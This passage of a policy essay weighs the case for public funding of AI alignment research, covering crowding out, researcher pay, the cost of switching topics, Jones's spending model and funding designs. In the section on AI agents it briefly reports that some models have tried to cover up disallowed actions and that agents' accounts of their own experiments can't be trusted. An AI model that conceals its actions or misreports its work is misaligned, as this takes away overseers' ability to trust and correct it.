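An alignment funder could describe a problem, such as harm from interacting AI systems, and let applicants choose the method. The Air Force had an easier job, though, because it could tell whether a new coating worked.

### Higher pay or more researchers

Goolsbee (1998) points out in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* that when the government spends more on research, a good part of the money goes into higher pay for the same people, because most research money pays salaries and the number of scientists in a field changes slowly. Spending totals do not show this effect. Goolsbee found it mainly among scientists connected with defence, such as physicists and aeronautical engineers. Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers did not get the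 same pay rises, according to the column *rerouting the pork barrel*.

Goolsbee estimates that ignoring pay rises makes research funding look 30 to 50 percent more effective than it is. For instance, if $30 of every extra $100 goes into raises, only $70 buys more research, and counting the full $100 overstates the gain by 43 percent. Organisations that get no public money also face higher pay. A computer maker has to match what defence contractors offer its engineers, so it can afford fewer of them.

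This would be hard to see in Howell's data. Suppose a firm that wins a grant hires an engineer from a firm that narrowly lost. The winner grows, the loser shrinks and the grant looks doubly effective, although the country has no more engineers than before. Howell found no sign that winners harmed losers within the programme, but that doesn't rule out harm to firms that never applied. Howell also reports that the first grant raised a firm's payroll by 29 percent, with about 19 percent more employees and 11 percent higher wages.

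Moretti and colleagues looked at whole industries, where a general rise in pay should show up. When public funding rose, the number of research workers grew much more than their average pay. Most of these results come from simple comparisons, because the estimates based on defence budgets were too imprecise except for French industries. The additional researchers may have come from other industries or countries, but physicists with defence clearances can't easily leave for other industries or countries.

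An older survey, *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (David, Hall and Toole, 1999), also found no consensus. It reviewed 35 years of statistical studies, called the findings "ambivalent", and complained that researchers often did not specify what experiment they had in mind. The effect of giving one firm a grant can differ from the effect of raising a whole country's research budget, because only the second is likely to change pay.

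Differences in conditions help explain these disagreements. Crowding in is most likely when a project is worthwhile but its owner can't raise the money, as with Howell's young firms. It is also likely when public money pays for something that later projects can reuse, such as a laboratory, a prototype or basic knowledge of how plants resist disease. Crowding out is most likely when the recipient already has money for the project. Even a well-chosen grant can displace other work if the project needs people who are already fully employed and take years to train.

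Public money could attract private money to alignment in an unusual way. Some organisations limit their dependence on Coefficient Giving, and a public grant could let them accept more of its money. But skilled alignment researchers are scarce, which is the condition Goolsbee worried about.

### The price of a new topic

Even when public money can't increase the number of researchers, it could be used to move some of them to neglected problems. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) measured how much this costs in medicine. NIH usually lets scientists propose whatever they like, but it sometimes sets money aside for a topic and invites applications. NIH staff told Myers that they often use these calls to fill gaps in what the agency funds.

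Myers used software to compare the text of each call with the earlier papers of roughly 140,000 scientists who might have applied. Texts that shared many rare terms got a high similarity score. This produced about 20 million pairs of a scientist and a call, and the scientist applied in only about one pair in 1,800. Myers then estimated how much the chance of applying rose with the similarity of the topic and with the money on offer, allowing for the extra competitors that a larger sum attracts.

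A topic's similarity to a scientist's earlier work mattered far more than money. To get a scientist to accept a topic one standard deviation less similar, NIH would have to offer about four times as much funding. The working paper's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), puts this at an extra $1m a year.

One standard deviation is a fairly small change. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A similar next project would be a dengue vaccine in monkeys. A project roughly one standard deviation further away would be a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV. Most people outside virology would struggle to tell these two projects apart, yet the second would need four times the funding to be as attractive to the virologist.

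NIH paid far less than that premium. Grants under its special calls were about 8 to 22 percent larger than ordinary ones, depending on the comparison, so the calls mostly attracted scientists who were already close to the topic. Myers found that the applicants were more productive, which might more than make up for the extra cost.

Switching topics is probably cheaper in alignment than in medicine, where a single piece of laboratory equipment often costs over $100,000. But an interpretability researcher who starts studying interacting AI systems still has to learn game theory and loses some of the advantage of past work. A funder that wants more research on these interactions would do better to look for game theorists and economists, as Britain's Alignment Project did. It could also support students who haven't specialised yet. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions*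 (2020) stresses that the costs of redirecting scientists are high once they have begun their careers.

### What $100m would buy

If a government started a programme that spent $100m a year on alignment research outside the frontier companies, its effect would depend mainly on how many qualified people it could find. The columnist Parmy Olson has remarked that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight, which suggests a few hundred people. Anthropic pays its fellows at a rate of about $200,000 a year and gives them another $180,000 a year for computing.

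Suppose 500 outside researchers each earn $200,000 a year and use $200,000 of computing and other support. The field then costs $200m a year, and the programme raises this to $300m. If support per person stays the same, the result depends on how many people enter the field when pay rises.

| | Number of researchers fixed | 1% more researchers for each 1% rise in pay | As many as needed at current pay |
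|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 500 | about 650 | 750 |
| Average pay | $400,000 | about $260,000 | $200,000 |
| Raises for existing researchers | $100m | about $30m | none |
| Spent on new researchers | none | about $70m | $100m |

If the number of researchers is fixed, employers competing for them bid up pay. The programme could still report an impressive result, since it would employ about 167 people at the new pay, but all of them would come from other organisations. The older funders would still spend $200m but would employ 333 people instead of 500. This is crowding out, even though no private funder has cut its budget.

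The programme might still be useful if those 167 people moved from topics that companies already study to topics that companies neglect, because the direction of research would change even though the amount did not. Myers's results suggest that many of them would resist moving, or that the programme would have to pay much more.

Hiring from the companies would cost much more, and even Resolution can't match the shares they offer. If Dan Braun's guess of a tenfold pay gap is right for some people, matching a $2m salary and adding the same support would cost $2.2m a year, so the whole $100m would pay for about 45 people.

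The number of researchers is unlikely to stay fixed for long, given how many people applied to the Alignment Project. At the earlier estimate of $125,000 each, $100m would pay for 800 fellowships like Anthropic's. In *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, Romer (2001) describes the same choice for science as a whole, between grants to employers, which increase the demand for researchers, and fellowships, which increase the supply. However, 800 fellows would need mentors, most of whom would have to come from the original 500 researchers.

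A government could therefore start small and grow the programme as newcomers become qualified. But a slow start makes less sense if powerful AI systems will arrive within a few years.

### Buying computing instead of people

AI agents that do research could make the limited supply of researchers less of a constraint. Anthropic's computing costs are running at close to $40bn a year, so another $100m of demand would barely affect the price of computing, whereas the same sum could double the pay of 500 researchers. If the programme spent the full $100m on computing, each of the 500 could use $200,000 more of it.

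How much this adds depends on how much of the work agents can do. Suppose a project takes a researcher ten weeks: six to write code and run experiments, and four to choose the question and check the results. If agents do all of the coding and experiments, the researcher can finish two and a half projects in the time one used to take. The 500 researchers would then produce as much as 1,250 would without agents, which is more than the programme could achieve by hiring even in the table's best case.

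If agents make mistakes that are hard to find, checking might take eight weeks instead of four. The same 500 people would produce as much as 625 people did before, slightly fewer than the 650 in the table's middle column. More computing power wouldn't help unless it also made the checking faster.

Evidence from 2026 supports some optimism about the first part of the work. In the Anthropic experiment described earlier, AI agents could work out what was wrong with an intentionally misaligned model. But the researchers had built the flaw, so they knew the right answer. With an ordinary model, nobody can look up whether the agent has found the real problem or missed a second one.

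Agents that study alignment may themselves be misaligned, and some models have already tried to cover up disallowed actions. A researcher therefore can't trust an agent's account of its own experiment without checking it. A second agent could do the checking, but two agents that come from the same model may share a flaw.

Proofs avoid much of this difficulty because a simple program can check them, but people still have to decide whether the theorem is useful for understanding a real AI system.

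Redirecting an agent to a new topic takes little more than new instructions, so the switching cost that Myers measured could almost disappear for the work agents do, though it would remain for the people who judge the results. For example, a government that wanted agents to study markets full of competing AI systems would still need some economists who could recognise a bad model of a market.

Public money for AI agents can also displace private money. A company that sells coding agents will probably pay to automate research on making them reliable, so publicly funded computing for that research would add little. ARIA avoided this risk when it cancelled its plan to train specialised AI systems.

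Cheap computing could also bring a new kind of agenda capture, in which the choice of topics depends on what AI agents do well. Proofs and experiments with a clear score would multiply, because agents can try thousands of versions and keep the best. Research on whether the score measures the right thing would grow more slowly, since it needs more human judgement. A funder that divided its money by results per dollar would fund more and more proofs and scored experiments. It could avoid this by reserving part of its budget for people whose work produces few countable results.

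## The case for public investment in alignment research, and the case against

The main reason to ask taxpayers to pay for some alignment research is that an AI accident could harm millions of people who never bought an AI product. If a misaligned system shut down a power grid, a hospital that used no AI would still lose its electricity. The developer would pay for only part of the damage.

Companies also have little commercial reason to fund some useful research. They can't sell a theory of why a training method fails, and they gain little from learning how agents with many different owners behave together. Governments can fund both. They can also pass laws that require developers to give researchers access to their models, which no other funder can do. Because governments don't usually sell the models they pay people to study, rival companies and a sceptical public may find the results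 easier to accept.

This case doesn't depend on unusual views about the distant future. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Some people want to prevent catastrophes mainly for the sake of the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley point out that this reasoning would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, so a democratic government can't base its policy on it.

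### What philanthropy leaves for governments to do

To justify an alignment programme, a government now has to find work that neither companies nor donors will support. In 2024, showing that companies neglected a topic was enough. But foundations can also pay for research with no product value, and Coefficient Giving alone is on track to commit more than $1bn to AI safety this year.

Private funders probably leave some worthwhile alignment research underfunded. None of Coefficient Giving's biggest known grants of 2026 was mainly for research on interactions between AI systems with different owners. Coefficient also expects to keep turning down good proposals to concentrate on its top priorities, and researchers whose work falls outside those priorities need another funder.

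Public money would also make the field's income more stable. Suppose that in any given year there is a 20 percent chance that donors cut their support sharply because AI shares have fallen, and a 20 percent chance that a government does so after an election. If the two risks are unrelated, the chance of both cutting support in the same year is only 4 percent. In practice the risks are somewhat related, since a crash in AI shares would also reduce tax revenue.

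Philanthropy has weakened the argument about access less than the other arguments for public investment. A donor can give a laboratory $160m but can't make a developer show that laboratory an unreleased model. However, this supports a law more than a research budget, because a legislature could require developers to give qualified researchers access and let foundations pay the researchers' salaries.

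The argument about trust is plausible but largely untested. The drug-trial studies measured how sponsorship affected what researchers reported, not whom the public believed. Governments aren't neutral about AI either. British ministers, for example, fund alignment research partly to encourage AI use. A finding would be most convincing if teams with different funders reached it independently. OpenAI makes a similar point when it calls for "uncorrelated work" outside the companies.

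### How much spending the risk could justify

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones (not the Jones of Jones and Summers) tries to calculate the right amount. He starts from the figure of about $10m that American agencies use as the value of a life when they set safety rules. This figure means, for example, that people would pay about $1,000 each to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying.

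By the same reasoning, avoiding a 1 percent chance of dying is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $86,000). Jones also compares AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP to limit a mortality risk of around 0.3 percent.

The right budget also depends on what the spending achieves. Jones's formula for the risk that remains can be written as:

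remaining risk = δ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^X]

Here δ is the risk of extinction with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that money could ever remove, and X is total spending in years of GDP. ξ is the share of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would remove.

In the baseline, δ is 1 percent, φ and ξ are both one half, and the danger comes after ten years. Spending a full year's GDP would therefore reduce the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. Optimal spending in the model is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the ten years, which would leave a risk of 0.67 percent. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP across these runs, but it was zero in a third of them because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. Gilson (2026) reports Jones's overall conclusion that the United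 States should spend at least 1 percent of GDP, or more than $310bn a year.

The baseline recommendation fails a simple check. Spending a year's GDP would cost each American about $86,000 and reduce the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10m a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person. Even the first dollars spent, which do the most good in this model, would return about 40 cents each. The model seems to use ten-year periods for spending but single years of consumption for the value of a life, which makes the benefit look ten times too large.

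Using the same units for both changes the answer a great deal. The table varies only the risk and keeps Jones's other baseline assumptions. The figures in the last column and the published formula's results for risks of 5 and 10 percent are new calculations.

| Risk with no spending | Yearly spending under the published formula | Yearly spending with matching units |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.8% of GDP | none |
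| 2% | 23.2% | none |
| 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 40% | 15.8% |

With matching units, spending is worthwhile only when the risk is above about 2.4 percent. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was higher, at 5 or 10 percent depending on the question. Anyone who accepts those estimates can still justify enormous spending, but Jones's claim that a 1 percent risk is enough doesn't hold in the baseline.

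The case for a modest budget depends much more on how effective the first few billion dollars would be. Spending $1bn a year for ten years would cost each American about $29. If a life is valued at $10m, this is worth paying if it lowers the risk by three in a million. Jones's baseline implies a reduction of about one in a million, because in the formula the first billion dollars does hardly more good than the thousandth billion. Early spending probably does much more good than later spending, if researchers find the easiest answers first. But nobody could measure the difference between one in a million and three in a million, so a government would have to rely on judgement.

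Jones also gives a simpler calculation, which assumes that spending 1 percent more lowers the risk by 0.01 percent of its current level. If the risk is 1 percent, that is a reduction of one in a million, worth $10 to each American. Spending should then grow until another 1 percent would cost each American $10, which happens at $1,000 each, or about $340bn in total. Jones presents this as 1.8 percent of GDP, which is roughly right if the country spends it all in one year. Spread over ten years, it is $34bn a year, or about 0.1 percent of GDP, which is still around 30 times what Coefficient expects to commit this year. However, the assumed effect of spending on the risk is a guess.

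Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach an even higher figure. They find that society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid existential risk from AI, even on a low estimate of that risk. But this is the value of eliminating the risk completely, and they don't estimate how much research could reduce it.

None of these sums is a budget for alignment research alone. Most of the cost of Covid-19 to Americans was economic activity they gave up, and Jones lists slowing AI development as another possible way to reduce the risk. If slowing down worked better than research, a large risk would still justify a large sacrifice, but not necessarily much spending on research.

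### Objections to public funding

Governments take longer than foundations to approve grants. Coefficient approved its grant for Jacob Tsimerman's institute in 12 days, while Britain's Alignment Project took seven months from its launch to its first awards. If a dangerous system has a 15 percent chance of arriving each year, a seven-month wait means about a 9 percent chance that the money comes too late. A new American programme could take much longer. According to congress.wiki's *Ensuring Safe and Ethical AI Development Through Safe AI Research Grants* (2025), a bill from Representative Kevin Kiley would give the National Academy of Sciences up to a year just to design a grant programme. If the first grants arrived after three years, the chance that the money comes too late would be 39 percent.

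A government can avoid some of this delay by adding money to a programme that already has reviewers and a list of good proposals, as OpenAI did when it gave £5.6m to the Alignment Project. It can also leave the most urgent projects to foundations and fund work that is useful over a longer period, such as training researchers.

A shortage of people may be a bigger problem than a shortage of money. Coefficient Giving names staff time as its main constraint, and says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. A government that hired reviewers from Coefficient, or researchers from Redwood, would not reduce the overall shortage. But the Alignment Project turned down 41 shortlisted proposals from teams that had already come forward. Universities also have mathematicians and economists who could review proposals in their own subjects, and few of them work for AI safety funders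 now. The shortage is a better argument for expanding public funding gradually than for spending nothing.

Alignment research can also make AI more capable. RLHF is the clearest example, since it helped turn language models into products people wanted to buy. In Gan's model, a regulator loses little by fixing safety research's share of computing power before anyone knows how well that research works, unless it also advances capabilities. A public funder can reduce this risk by asking whether a company would fund the project anyway. If so, public money is likely to speed up product development and displace private money. By this standard, research on whether a safety test measures the right thing is a better candidate for public funding than research on making agents reliable. But a funder can't identify every commercially useful project this way, because a basic discovery can become commercially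 useful years later.

Many people object to public funding because they think AI companies should pay for the risks they create. Gan estimates that paying customers account for well under half of one frontier company's spending on computing, so the company has other computing it could move to safety. Taxpayers could reasonably resent paying to fix a product whose owners stand to become billionaires. This is a strong objection to a government paying the whole cost, but a government can tax the companies and let independent reviewers choose which research to fund.

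In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) give three good reasons to tax AI: paying for oversight, discouraging harmful activity and sharing the gains. But they warn that companies might move computing abroad, and that officials would struggle to separate AI from other uses of a data centre. In the United States, tax bills have a political advantage because Congress can pass them with a simple majority, while many other bills need a larger one.

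Secrecy is harder to deal with. In talks that began in summer 2026 and stayed secret for months, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration asked them to pause the work, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, worried that China might steal the results. VandeHei compares the agency's wider, largely hidden scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime", but approves of how officials handled the encryption problem.

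According to reports in June 2026, the White House had ordered CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to stop publishing its findings. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) asks the administration to let the centre keep publishing where possible, because other researchers build on its results. The letter also describes that month's executive order, which set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The order lets the NSA's director decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

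Secrecy like this could damage alignment research, which depends on people checking one another's work. The Alignment Project's topics even include cryptography, because some cryptographic methods for checking an untrusted computer might also help people supervise AI. But the companies that the administration asked to pause were doing private research, so refusing public money doesn't protect researchers from such requests. Public funding adds another risk if a security agency controls the grants. A government can reduce that risk by putting a science agency in charge and giving researchers the right to publish, with short delays for findings that would help an attacker.

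### Who pays and who chooses

Each way of funding alignment research gives a different group control over the topics.

| Design | Who pays | Who chooses the topics | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open grants | Taxpayers | Researchers propose and reviewers select | No access to unreleased models |
| Public laboratory | Taxpayers | Its directors, under ministers | Low pay and political pressure |
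| Public computing | Taxpayers, or companies that donate it | Mostly researchers | Doesn't pay salaries |
| Matched levy | AI companies and taxpayers | A joint board | Companies may dominate the board |
| Required share of company budgets | AI companies | AI companies | They can relabel product work as safety |
| Prizes | Usually taxpayers | Whoever sets the challenge | Works only if judges can recognise success |
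| Tax credits | Taxpayers, through lost revenue | AI companies | May pay for research already planned |

Some of the most detailed proposals are for tax credits. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025) proposes a 25 percent credit for research on AI security and responsible development. The group is an advocacy organisation, and its eight qualifying areas include data privacy and governance as well as alignment. Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025) adds that companies would have to spend more than they had the year before and publish their findings.

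The publication rule is a good idea, but the credit would do little to change which problems companies study. Suppose a company is considering two projects that cost $10m each. The first would bring in $5m for the company and far more for the public, and the second would bring in $12m for the company. With the credit, each project costs $7.5m. The company would still lose $2.5m on the first, and its gain on the second would rise from $2m to $4.5m.

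The credit could also be expensive. If it covered all qualifying research, a company that raised its spending from $1.2bn to $1.21bn would receive about $300m for $10m of extra research. Covering only the increase would cost the government $2.5m, but it would give the company much less reason to raise its spending.

Mirit Eyal and Yonathan Arbel, law professors at the University of Alabama, want tax incentives modelled on the US credit for rare-disease drugs, according to TaxProf Blog. The drug credit steers research because it excludes common diseases. An equivalent for alignment would have to cover only neglected topics, such as how AI agents with different owners interact, and officials would have to update the list of topics as companies' interests changed.

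Requiring companies to spend a fixed share of their budgets on safety would raise far more money. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a share of at least a third. Anthropic used about 6 percent of its R&D computing for safety in one week of July 2026, so a third would be more than five times as much. If the company's R&D computing costs $20bn a year, a third would be about $6.7bn, more than six times what Coefficient expects to commit.

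But the companies would still decide what to study. A developer could meet the target by teaching its chatbot to follow instructions better and calling this alignment. Gan notes that regulators can measure computing fairly easily, but that it is harder to tell safety research from capability research. Applied to one frontier company's 2026 accounts, Gan's model suggests that customers would lose less, for the same reduction in danger, if the extra computing came from capability research rather than from the computing that serves them.

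A levy could be much smaller because it would support work that companies don't already do. A charge of 0.25 percent on Anthropic's computing costs would raise about $100m a year, and the total would double if a government matched it, as Australia's does for farm research. Who sits on the board then matters more than the rate. If companies held most of the seats, taxpayers could be matching money for research on better products. The board would be more likely to fund research that companies avoid if most of its members were outside researchers and public representatives.

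Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* similarly proposes that frontier companies pay into a shared fund for outside assessments, so that no assessor depends on the company it is judging. A compulsory fund wouldn't end just because its members lost interest. The AI Safety Fund, which companies joined voluntarily, seems to be winding down.

The larger American plans to tax AI would spend the money on things other than alignment research. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in shares, to start a public investment fund. According to the *American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary*, the fund would spend 5 percent of its value each year on direct payments to Americans and on needs such as health care, education and housing. Senator Mark Kelly has proposed an AI Horizon Fund, financed by technology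 companies, to support workers, infrastructure and environmental protection. Jones raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research, but doesn't propose a rate.

Public computing would help researchers who have salaries but can't afford large experiments. A bill from Representative Ted Lieu would give American researchers shared computing and data through a National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, according to PRIA's *American Leadership in AI Act*. In Britain, the computing may come from industry instead. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) reports a five-year pledge worth about $50m a year, more than the Alignment Project has awarded in total. Nvidia sells chips to most AI developers, so it has less stake in how any one model performs, though it depends on the industry's growth. Neither scheme would give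 researchers the weights of a frontier model.

Prizes suit problems with a result that judges can check, such as a proof or a tool that finds a planted flaw. They would not have helped much with RLHF, whose value became clear only after people had built products with it. With a prize, the government also pays only for success, so researchers need other funding in the meantime, which favours companies and well-funded laboratories. *The Great American AI Act*, a draft bill from Representative Obernolte's office, includes a section on federal "grand challenges", a common name for such competitions.

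Open grants and public laboratories need more money from taxpayers, but they give a government the most control over direction. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, wants the American government to set research priorities, create a consortium and start a fellowship for technical talent. One problem it lists, which companies have done little work on, is how to prepare for a world with many advanced AI agents. Kiley's bill could lead to a broad grant programme, but it leaves the academy to propose the budget, and Congress had taken no further action on the bill after its introduction in December 2025.

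Congress has approved smaller sums, which lean towards measurement. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that the 2026 budget gives up to $55m to AI research and measurement at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the agency that houses CAISI. By comparison, the White House has promised $5bn to bring AI into government-backed science, according to Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026). Reserving 2 percent of that for alignment would provide $100m.
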